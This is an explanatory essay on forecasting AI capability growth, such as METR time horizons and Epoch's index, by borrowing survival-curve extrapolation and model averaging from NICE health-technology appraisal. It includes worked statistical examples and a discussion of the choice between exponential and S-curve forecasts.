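# Averaging over growth curves to forecast AI capabilities, and deciding when to wait for more data

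## How medicine extends short survival records, and what an AI capability trend is

Model averaging combines forecasts from several mathematical curves. A forecaster fits each curve to the same record, assigns the curves weights that sum to one, and adds up the weighted forecasts. Health economists use it to predict how long patients will live on a new drug when the trial has run for only a year or two. AI forecasters face a problem that looks much the same. Measurements of what AI systems can do go back only a few years, and more than one growth curve fits them tolerably well, but the curves give very different forecasts. Whether the medical method works for AI is an open question.

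### Why health bodies forecast from immature trials

Many countries have a public body that judges whether a new treatment is worth its price. England's is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). It compares the extra cost of a drug with the extra health the drug brings, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A drug that helps people live longer keeps benefiting them for as long as they live, so the comparison has to cover their whole lifetimes.

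The trial almost never lasts until every patient has died. NICE tries to publish its recommendation at about the time regulators license the drug, and by then many of the patients in the trial are still alive. Analysts call such data immature, usually when fewer than half of the patients have died, though there is no formal threshold. *Prevalence of immature survival data for anti-cancer drugs* (Gibbons and Latimer, 2024) reviewed 102 NICE appraisals of cancer drugs published between January 2018 and July 2022. In 57 of them (56%), the manufacturer had submitted immature survival data, and on average only a quarter of the patients in those trials had died.

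Analysts extend a trial's survival record by fitting a curve to the months they have and following it until everyone has died. If NICE counted only the survival observed before the trial ended, it would credit the drug with nothing afterwards. Latimer (2011) warns in *Survival Analysis for Economic Evaluations Alongside Clinical Trials*, a guidance document for people preparing NICE submissions, that the resulting estimate of its benefit is likely to be too low.

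### A survival record with five patients

A survival curve shows the share of patients still alive at each point after treatment starts. Suppose five patients start a drug in a 12-month trial. Three die, at months 3, 6 and 10. The fourth is alive at month 8 but then moves abroad, and the fifth is alive when the trial ends. Statisticians call the last two observations censored because the times of death are unknown. We know only that one patient was alive at month 8 and the other at month 12.

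Leaving out the censored patients would be a mistake because it would keep only the three who died early, after 6.3 months on average. The usual estimate, the Kaplan–Meier curve, counts each patient for as long as they are under observation. It starts at 100%. The first death removes one of five patients and lowers the curve to 80%, and the second removes one of the remaining four and lowers it to 60%. The patient who moves abroad drops out of the count without lowering the curve. Two patients remain under observation at month 10, so the death that month halves the curve to 30%, where it stays until the trial closes.

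Average survival is the area under this curve. For the first 12 months the area is (3 × 1) + (3 × 0.8) + (4 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.3) = 8.4 months. This is called the restricted mean survival time because it counts only the time patients live before a stated cut-off. Health bodies want the area under the whole curve, including its tail. They use the mean rather than the median because it accounts for the chance of death over a lifetime across all patients, as Latimer and Adler (2022) explain in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*. The median can miss a small group who live for many years.

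To estimate the tail, analysts need the hazard, the rate of death among patients still alive. The five patients spent a total of 39 months under observation (3 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12), and three died, so the average hazard was 3/39, or about 7.7% a month. If the hazard stayed at that rate indefinitely, mean survival would be 39/3 = 13 months. That assumption adds 4.6 months to the 8.4 that the trial supports directly.

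Real records have more patients, but estimates for the last months still rest on very few of them. *Generalized Linear Models for Flexible Parametric Modeling of the Hazard Function* (Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 686 women with breast cancer, where the event was recurrence or death. The 24th month began with 469 patients under observation. During that month, seven had an event and four were censored. Counting each censored patient for half the month leaves 467 at risk, so the monthly hazard is 7/467, or 1.5%. By the 88th month, only one patient remained under observation.

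### How three curves agree for a year and then part

The standard curves in this work differ in what they assume about the hazard. In an exponential curve, the hazard is constant. In a Weibull curve, it can either rise or fall steadily. In a log-normal curve, it rises to a peak and then declines, which might suit a cancer that kills the frailest patients early and leaves a hardier group behind.

In an invented trial, 70% of patients are alive at 12 months, and all three curves pass through that point. The Weibull curve's hazard rises gently (shape parameter 1.2), and the log-normal curve's hazard peaks at around month 6.

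| | Exponential | Weibull | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at 3 months | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Alive at 6 months | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Alive at 12 months | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Hazard at 5 years, per month | 3.0% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Alive at 5 years | 17% | 9% | 25% |
| Mean survival | 34 months | 27 months | 61 months |

During the trial, the curves are never more than three percentage points apart. With 200 patients, chance alone would move the 12-month figure by about that much, so the data could hardly favour one curve over another. After the trial there are no data, and each curve depends on its own assumption about the hazard. The log-normal's mean survival is more than twice the Weibull's, and nearly all of the difference comes from the years after the trial.

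Differences of this size occur in real decisions. Latimer and Adler describe NICE's appraisal of pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, for advanced cancer of the oesophagus. The committee judged that four ways of extending the survival data were credible. The gain per patient ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 QALYs across the four, and the cost per QALY was twice as high under the least optimistic as under the most optimistic. Immature data can also lead analysts to underestimate a drug's benefit, as happened in one NICE appraisal. Gibbons and Latimer cite an earlier review that redid the calculation with later survival data, and the cost per QALY halved.

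### What an AI capability trend measures

AI capability has no natural unit like months of life, so researchers have had to construct one. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an AI model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Health economists also use "time horizon" for the period over which they count costs and benefits, but here it always has METR's meaning.

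Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took a person a few seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script) and some took a working day (rewriting a trading program to run about thirty times faster). They timed skilled people on the tasks and then had AI models attempt the same ones. For each AI model they fitted a curve giving the probability of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

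log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects how able the AI model is, and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is one half, so the 50% time horizon is the *t* at which log₂ *t* = α/β. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading AI model of early 2025.

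A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI model works. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. For example, GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest.

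The other common measure is a composite index, which combines scores from many tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the research group's Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early AI models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. The index addresses this by estimating each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on one scale. An AI model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and higher when its capability is greater. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, an AI model at 140 should score about 25% and one at 150 about 72%. An index covers a wider range of tasks than a time horizon, but a ten-point gain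 has no plain meaning, unlike a change from one hour to two.

Researchers plot both measures against each AI model's release date, which turns a ranking of models into a record of progress and lets a forecaster ask when some level will arrive. The release date is not used to estimate either measure, so the growth in the plot is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian stress for the time horizon. Both measures depend on having hard enough tasks. METR warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

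### The shapes that growth can take

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, such as ten minutes of time horizon a month, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. If the time horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, it is *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. This is a straight line on a log scale, where each step up the axis is a doubling. Kwa and colleagues found exponential growth from 2019 to early 2025, with a doubling about every seven months, though they thought growth might have sped up in 2024.

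In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the line on the log scale bends upwards. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling.

The shape of an AI capability trend depends on which measure is plotted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, found that the capability of leading AI models rose roughly linearly over time. It also found that capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. By the paper's conversion, a year's rise in capability multiplied the time horizon by about 7.6.

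The shapes separate in the same way as the survival curves. A time horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months reaches 3.3 hours after a year. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches 3.4 hours. On an S-curve with the same early pace and a ceiling of 40 hours, it reaches 3.1 hours. These would be hard to tell apart with real measurements. After four years, the exponential gives 116 hours, or about three working weeks. The superexponential curve gives about 2,000 hours, or a working year, and the S-curve gives 30 hours. The highest and lowest forecasts are then six doublings apart.

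METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (one kind of superexponential curve) did, and because growth has shown no sign of slowing. METR adds that if a forecaster fits an S-curve to its early part alone, small differences in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a fair reason to distrust any particular ceiling but a weaker reason to suppose that there isn't one, just as a steady hazard during a trial is weak evidence about the hazard in year five.

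A forecaster with such a record needs to know whether weighting several curves gives a better forecast than choosing the best-looking one, and when it is worth waiting for more data before acting on the forecast. NICE faces the second question too, and can postpone its answer by placing a drug in the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for the treatment while more evidence is collected. It did this with 22 of the 57 drugs with immature data. For the drugs that NICE reappraised after their time in the fund, the extra data collection had taken 32 months on average. An analyst can use the medical method to answer both questions in one calculation, because the weighted curves that produce the forecast also predict what further data would probably look like, and the analyst can use that prediction to work out what the data would be worth.

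## Defining the forecast and preparing the capability series

Health economists get most of their set-up from the clinical trial. Death has one definition, months are the natural unit, and the trial protocol specifies the patients. An AI forecaster has to choose what to predict, on what scale, from which AI models and from what starting date. Some of these choices change a forecast as much as the choice of curve does.

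### Forecasting a level or a date

A forecaster can predict the time horizon on a given date, or when it will pass a given threshold. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of the first kind. In January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra guessed a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra's guess for the end of the year had risen to more than 100 hours.

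Which kind of forecast to use depends on the decision. If a law takes effect in January 2028, its drafters need to know how capable AI models will be then. A company that needs 18 months to build a safeguard needs to know the probability that models will reach the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

When growth is exponential, level forecasts and date forecasts are easy to convert into each other, because an error of one doubling in the level is an error of one doubling time in the date. But an S-curve may level off below the threshold, in which case there is no date to forecast, and an average date across several curves has no meaning. Forecasting the probability of passing the threshold by a given date is safer. For a series that never falls, such as the longest time horizon so far, this equals the probability that the level on that date is above the threshold, so one calculation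 gives both.

The forecaster must also choose a success rate. A 50% time horizon might be enough for someone who will check every output, but not for someone who plans to let the AI model work unsupervised. METR reports 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could then distort the result.

### Whether capability has a scale

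Calling AI progress "exponential" or "slowing down" is a claim about amounts of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such claims need an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere, just as one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks AI capability has no such scale. A small gain in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Differences in Elo ratings, which are used in chess, correspond to chances of winning, but only within the contest. The spacing of units on Epoch's index, as with IQ, comes from the statistical model behind it.

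The same AI progress can look steady, accelerating or slowing, depending on how it is measured. Suppose leading AI models have time horizons of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours in successive years, and the odds of success on any task double whenever the time horizon does. The time horizon follows a straight line on a log scale, but a steepening curve when plotted in hours. On a benchmark made up entirely of four-hour tasks, the same models score 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%, and progress seems to be levelling off.

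The choice of scale matters less for the target than for the curve. If an AI model first succeeds at half of all 40-hour tasks in March, that date is the same on any scale. But a trend that is straight on one scale can bend on another, so anyone who extends a straight line assumes that progress will stay steady on that scale.

Time horizon escapes part of Lewis's objection, because its units are hours of human work. It doesn't follow that each doubling is an equal step in difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula makes difficulty rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve *f*, the same for every AI model, which could bend but never fall:

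log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

They also plotted each AI model's ability, α, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). So the straight line on METR's chart also corresponds to steady growth in α, which isn't measured in human time. Lewis could fairly reply that the spacing of the α scale also comes from a formula.

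The relation may not hold for tasks longer than those METR has tried. Nguyen and Fithian point out that *f* could turn flat or steep again beyond a day. Cotra gives a reason to expect some change, which is that longer projects are easier to divide. People can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month-long software project and should almost always divide a year-long one. If most very long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

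### Which AI models belong in the series

METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable AI models. Its capacity is limited, so it skips some releases. After its May 2026 update, it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A gap in the series may therefore reflect METR's workload rather than a pause in progress.

If a forecaster includes every release that METR has measured, the slope will depend partly on how many small, cheap AI models METR happened to test. Keeping only models that set a new record suits a question about the best available system, but it introduces a bias because a model is more likely to set a record when measurement error has pushed its score up. These errors are largest for the newest models.

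Some forecasters would rather use the best time horizon available on each day. This describes what users had access to, but it repeats one measurement daily until the next record. A dozen AI models become hundreds of rows, and the fit looks far more certain than it is. (Even separate releases are not fully independent, since developers reuse methods and data.)

The choice of which models to include can change the apparent shape of growth. In November 2026, LessWrong user dprkay redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's AI models several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). One version included only public models, another only the Opus family, and another the largest family at each date (Opus, then Mythos). dprkay also drew new trend lines without the Sonnet models, and found that the data fitted quite well with a jump when Mythos arrived and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. A forecaster who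 extends that series has to decide whether the jump will recur, a question that hardly comes up if the series ends with Opus.

### Where the observation window starts

A long observation window has more data, but it helps only if the early years resemble the years ahead. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports about 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update. The last column below extrapolates at each rate from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours.

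| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times | 130 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 185 hours |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times | 510 hours |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,200 hours |

Every row uses an exponential curve, yet the highest forecast is about nine times the lowest. The recent rates may better predict near-term growth, but the 2025 figure came from less than eight months of releases. The oldest measurements have problems too. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era, and some of the estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. If the window starts with those models, some of its least reliable points are at one end,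 where they affect the slope most. The forecaster should choose two or three starting dates before seeing the forecasts, and report the results from each.

### How METR turns passes and failures into a time horizon

METR produces its trend in two stages, which Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, sets out. It estimates a time horizon for each AI model, then fits a straight line through the logarithms of those time horizons against release date. In the first stage, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

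*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

This is the curve from the previous section, rearranged to show the 50% time horizon, *h*, directly. β is again its slope. METR finds the *h* and β that make an AI model's passes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√*n* so that large families don't dominate the fit. The time horizon at any other success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

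Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. This shallow slope implies a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task. The formula has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. An AI model that gets better at hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% time horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January.

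In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR examined how much such choices matter. He altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% time horizon nearly doubled. AI models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper.

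Until March 2026, METR also mistakenly penalized large values of β (regularization), which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, changed those of earlier models less, and tended to raise those of the weakest. Errors of this kind distort a forecast more than a uniform error would, because they raise the latest values in the series and steepen the trend.

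Barry also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One was the Weibull curve from survival analysis, with failure at a task in place of death. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%, and most gave a lower 50% time horizon than METR's formula. He also tested how well each method predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The method that predicted best gave every AI model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian used that version as their baseline, and their flexible curve was more accurate on held-out tasks by all 12 of their measures. For the most capable AI models, the two gave nearly the same answer.

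The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR usually takes the geometric mean of several people's successful times, but for 29% of the tasks it has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate. Barry calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably ranked that high partly because someone overestimated their lengths. This inflates the best AI models' time horizons, which depend most on those tasks.

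To gauge the effect, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would cut Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon by 25–40% under METR's formula. The method extrapolates beyond the data, and Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers. He considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any analysis choice. When he used only METR's private tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because this excluded five public machine-learning tasks on which it did well.

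### The task ceiling

METR estimates its confidence intervals by redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. Cotra reports that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at a doubling every four months. The suite had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours and none longer than 30. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, so few tasks remained that could establish an upper limit.

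In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An AI model above this limit is censored, like a patient who is still alive when a trial ends. Dropping these models would remove the most capable ones and make growth appear to level off. Treating their point estimates as exact would be just as bad. The forecaster can instead record each one as "more than 16 hours", as in survival analysis, or use its whole interval in the fit.

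Kinniment and colleagues moved to a new task suite in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old suite. Faisal reports that recent AI models such as GPT-6 Astra reach a time horizon of about a working week on these tasks, and that growth is still exponential.

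Longer tasks should raise the ceiling, but many of their lengths are estimated rather than timed, and Barry's analysis suggests that estimates are noisier. The new suite also makes old forecasts harder to score. A working week is near the top of Cotra's January range and well short of the March guess, but Cotra was forecasting for tasks like those in the old suite. Forecasters should state in advance which suite they will use for scoring. If a series joins old values to new ones, a change of tasks may also look like growth.

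The AI models did much worse on the update's tests of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore best read as a rate for work with checkable answers.

### Why growth rates are steadier than levels

METR counts only successful human attempts when it sets a task's length, and treats that length as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the failed attempts and the uncertainty included. Counting failures raised time horizons by 28–47%, whereas Barry's noise correction lowered them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every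 version of the analysis.

Multiplying every time horizon by the same number adds a constant on a log scale, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would shift the date of any threshold, near or distant, by a little over four months. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with forecast distance, but a 10% error would take about four years to shift the date by as much.

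ErnestScribbler varied the human times but did not vary the observation window or the choice of AI models, either of which can move the doubling time by much more than 10%. The available data also can't show whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those people would have finished faster than a typical professional, making the longest tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it has been.

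### Benchmark tasks and real work

A forecaster might have a good estimate of the trend on METR's tasks and still be wrong about AI at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's for the same AI models. For the best AI models available on 1 September 2026, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate would be about 12 minutes.

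A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a year and a half of growth at METR's current pace. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark tasks being less messy than real work, because a computer has to be able to mark them as passed or failed. METR agrees with much of this. It says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that AI models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

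A large ratio could also have other causes. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly by METR, and 26.7 hours is well above the level at which METR's old suite was reliable. METR's human times also come from people new to a project. A company's own staff know the code and would finish sooner, so comparing the same AI performance with their times gives a shorter time horizon.

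Naam also responds to the objection that some real requests are impossible. If 15% of requests are impossible, an AI model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope like that of Opus 4.6, this alone makes the 80% time horizon ten times shorter.

For a forecast, it matters most whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is constant. If real work lags benchmarks by a fixed factor, the forecaster can take the growth rate from METR's series and lower the level. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months of data are too few to establish a separate growth rate, but they are enough to make a fixed factor doubtful. A forecaster whose decision concerns real work should therefore allow for slower growth as well as a lower level.

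## Choosing the candidate curves

An average includes only the forecasts that forecasters choose to put in it. Health economists start from a standard list of curves and have written guidance on which ones to exclude, but AI forecasters have to draw up their own list. They have used much the same data to produce both curves that level off within months and curves that become infinite before 2030.

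### The standard survival curves

*NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14* (Latimer, 2011) tells analysts preparing submissions to NICE to consider six curves, which differ in how the hazard can change over time. The document comes from NICE's Decision Support Unit (DSU), a group of university researchers.

| Curve | Hazard at time *t* | Shapes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | λ | Constant |
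| Weibull | λγ*t*^(γ−1) | Rises throughout or falls throughout |
| Gompertz | λe^(θ*t*) | Rises or falls by a fixed percentage each month |
| Log-logistic | e^θ κ*t*^(κ−1) / (1 + e^θ *t*^κ) | Falls throughout, or peaks and then falls |
| Log-normal | No simple formula | Peaks and then falls |
| Generalised gamma | No simple formula | Rises, falls, peaks, or falls and then rises |

None of these hazards can change direction twice, but a real hazard might. Cancer trials admit fairly fit patients, so the death rate starts low. It rises as the disease advances, falls once the sickest patients have died, and rises again many years later because the survivors are old. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21* (Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) describes more flexible curves for such cases.

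One of them is the spline. A Weibull curve is a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of the total hazard since the start of treatment against the logarithm of time. A spline model replaces that line with several cubic curves, joined smoothly at points called knots. With enough knots, it can follow almost any hazard seen during the trial. After the last knot it becomes a straight line again, so it forecasts much as a Weibull curve would, with a slope that depends on the last part of the record.

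A cure model assumes that some share of patients, π, will never die of the disease. If *S*ᵤ(*t*) is survival among the others, survival overall is

*S*(*t*) = π + (1 − π) *S*ᵤ(*t*)

With π at 20%, the curve never drops below 20%. The curve covers only deaths from the disease, and the analyst adds other deaths from population statistics. Rutherford and colleagues call cure models "a tool to force a plateau". They warn that a trial with few patients left near the end can appear to have reached a plateau when people are still dying at a low rate. S-curves for AI have the same problem.

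### Screening for plausibility

Latimer says that a curve must fit the trial data and be believable beyond the trial, and that a curve that meets only one of these tests is probably unsuitable. For example, if a disease registry shows 10% of similar patients alive at five years, a curve that gives 0% or 40% is suspect. Analysts should try several curves, drop those that fail either test, and show how the result changes with each remaining curve. Latimer reviewed 45 NICE cancer appraisals completed by the end of 2009 and found that only 17 had tried more than one curve and none had fully justified its choice.

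The second test matters more when most of the forecast lies outside the data. Rutherford and colleagues simulated a trial with three years of follow-up and extended the fitted curves to 40 years. They scored each curve by AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The two curves with the best scores gave the worst forecasts. The Weibull curve had the worst score but gave the most accurate forecast, though it was still not very accurate. In every fitted curve, the risk of death was falling when the trial ended and kept falling, until the curve implied that the cancer patients were less likely to die than healthy people of the same age. Plotting general population mortality beside the curves would have ruled them all out.

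More data did not always help. In another simulated trial, Rutherford and colleagues extended the follow-up from three years to five. A spline model that included background mortality improved, but one without it got worse, because the extra data did not correct its assumption about old age.

Analysts who judge plausibility after seeing the curves risk bias, because they can find a reason to prefer whichever curve is convenient. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on how to obtain and report experts' views of long-term survival. AI forecasters could do something similar with little effort by writing down which forecasts they would consider absurd before they fit any curves.

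### A matching set for AI

Suppose the longest time horizon was 4.7 minutes four years ago, 75 minutes two years ago, and is 40 hours now. These figures are invented but not far from the real ones. The horizon doubled four times in the first two years and five times in the next two. In the table, *y* is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and *t* is in years.

| Curve | Formula | Largest miss on the record (doublings) | Time horizon two years from now |
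|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | 0.3 | 800 hours |
| Line with a trend break | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − τ) | 0 | 1,300 hours |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | 0 | 2,600 hours |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *p* log₂(*t* − *t*₀) | 0.7 | 275 hours |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* − *m* log₂(*t*꜀ − *t*) | 0 | 4,100 hours |
| S-curve | *y* = log₂ *C* − log₂(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*ₘ))) | 0.4 | 140 hours |

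The trend break (τ) is two years ago, the power law starts ten years ago (*t*₀), and the S-curve's ceiling (*C*) is 160 hours, about a working month. The zero misses don't count in a curve's favor, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can often pass exactly through three points. The power law and the S-curve miss because they can only bend downwards on a log scale, and this record bends slightly upwards. All the misses are small compared with the uncertainty in a single recent measurement (the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.6 doublings wide), but the highest and lowest forecasts are nearly five doublings apart.

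Each shape would follow from a different account of progress:

- **Straight line.** Developers multiply computing power and other inputs at a steady rate, and each multiplication buys the same number of doublings.
- **Trend break.** A new method changes the pace once and for good. The obvious candidate is training AI models to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024.
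- **Quadratic.** The growth rate itself rises by the same amount every year, perhaps because investment keeps accelerating. With a negative *c* it falls instead.
- **Power law.** Inputs pile up at a constant rate instead of multiplying, as with a research staff of fixed size, so each doubling takes longer than the last.
- **Hyperbolic.** Each doubling makes the next one easier. Doubling times shrink towards zero and the time horizon becomes infinite at *t*꜀, about seven years from now in this example.
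- **S-curve.** Something runs out, such as suitable training data or what a technique can deliver.

A forecaster has no population mortality rate to check these against, but can still do some screening. They can exclude any S-curve with a ceiling below what AI models have already achieved. If they include a hyperbola, they need to state a date, well before *t*꜀, after which they will stop using it.

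### Has the S-curve already turned?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. An S-curve rises fastest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. According to the paper, METR had reported that an S-curve fit put this point far in the future, but the paper's own fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

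Much of this result comes from the scale Ge and colleagues used. They minimized squared errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR uses its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a factor-of-two error for an AI model with a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as the same error for one with a 4-minute horizon, so the fit mostly describes the latest few releases and the early years hardly affect it. Ge and colleagues report a squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR didn't fit its curve to minimize that error.

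The invented record shows why METR warns against estimating a ceiling from the left side of the curve. With a ceiling of 160 hours, the S-curve misses the data by at most 0.42 doublings. Raising the ceiling to 400 hours reduces the largest error to 0.37 doublings, and removing it gives the straight line, whose largest error is 0.33. No real measurements could distinguish the three curves, but their forecasts after two years are 140, 280 and 800 hours.

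The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted made a testable prediction that failed. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve was halfway to its ceiling at the inflection, the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. For the later Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the 95% interval (5.3 hours) is above the implied ceiling. Growth was also faster than the curve predicted. On an S-curve, proportional growth at the inflection has dropped to half its early rate, so doublings should have been taking twice as long as they did at first. Instead, METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

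Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) plots the next AI model released against the predicted curve. It compares the paper with the World Energy Outlook, which it says predicts every year that solar power growth will level off. It concludes that exponentials do eventually flatten, but not necessarily at the moment someone analyses them.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying AI model and one for reasoning. The first curve inflects in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They also proved that the product of any number of identical S-curves, evenly spaced in time, grows exponentially until the first inflection, slows as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last.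 Continued exponential growth would therefore require a supply of new breakthroughs, which is a reasonable account of how technologies progress.

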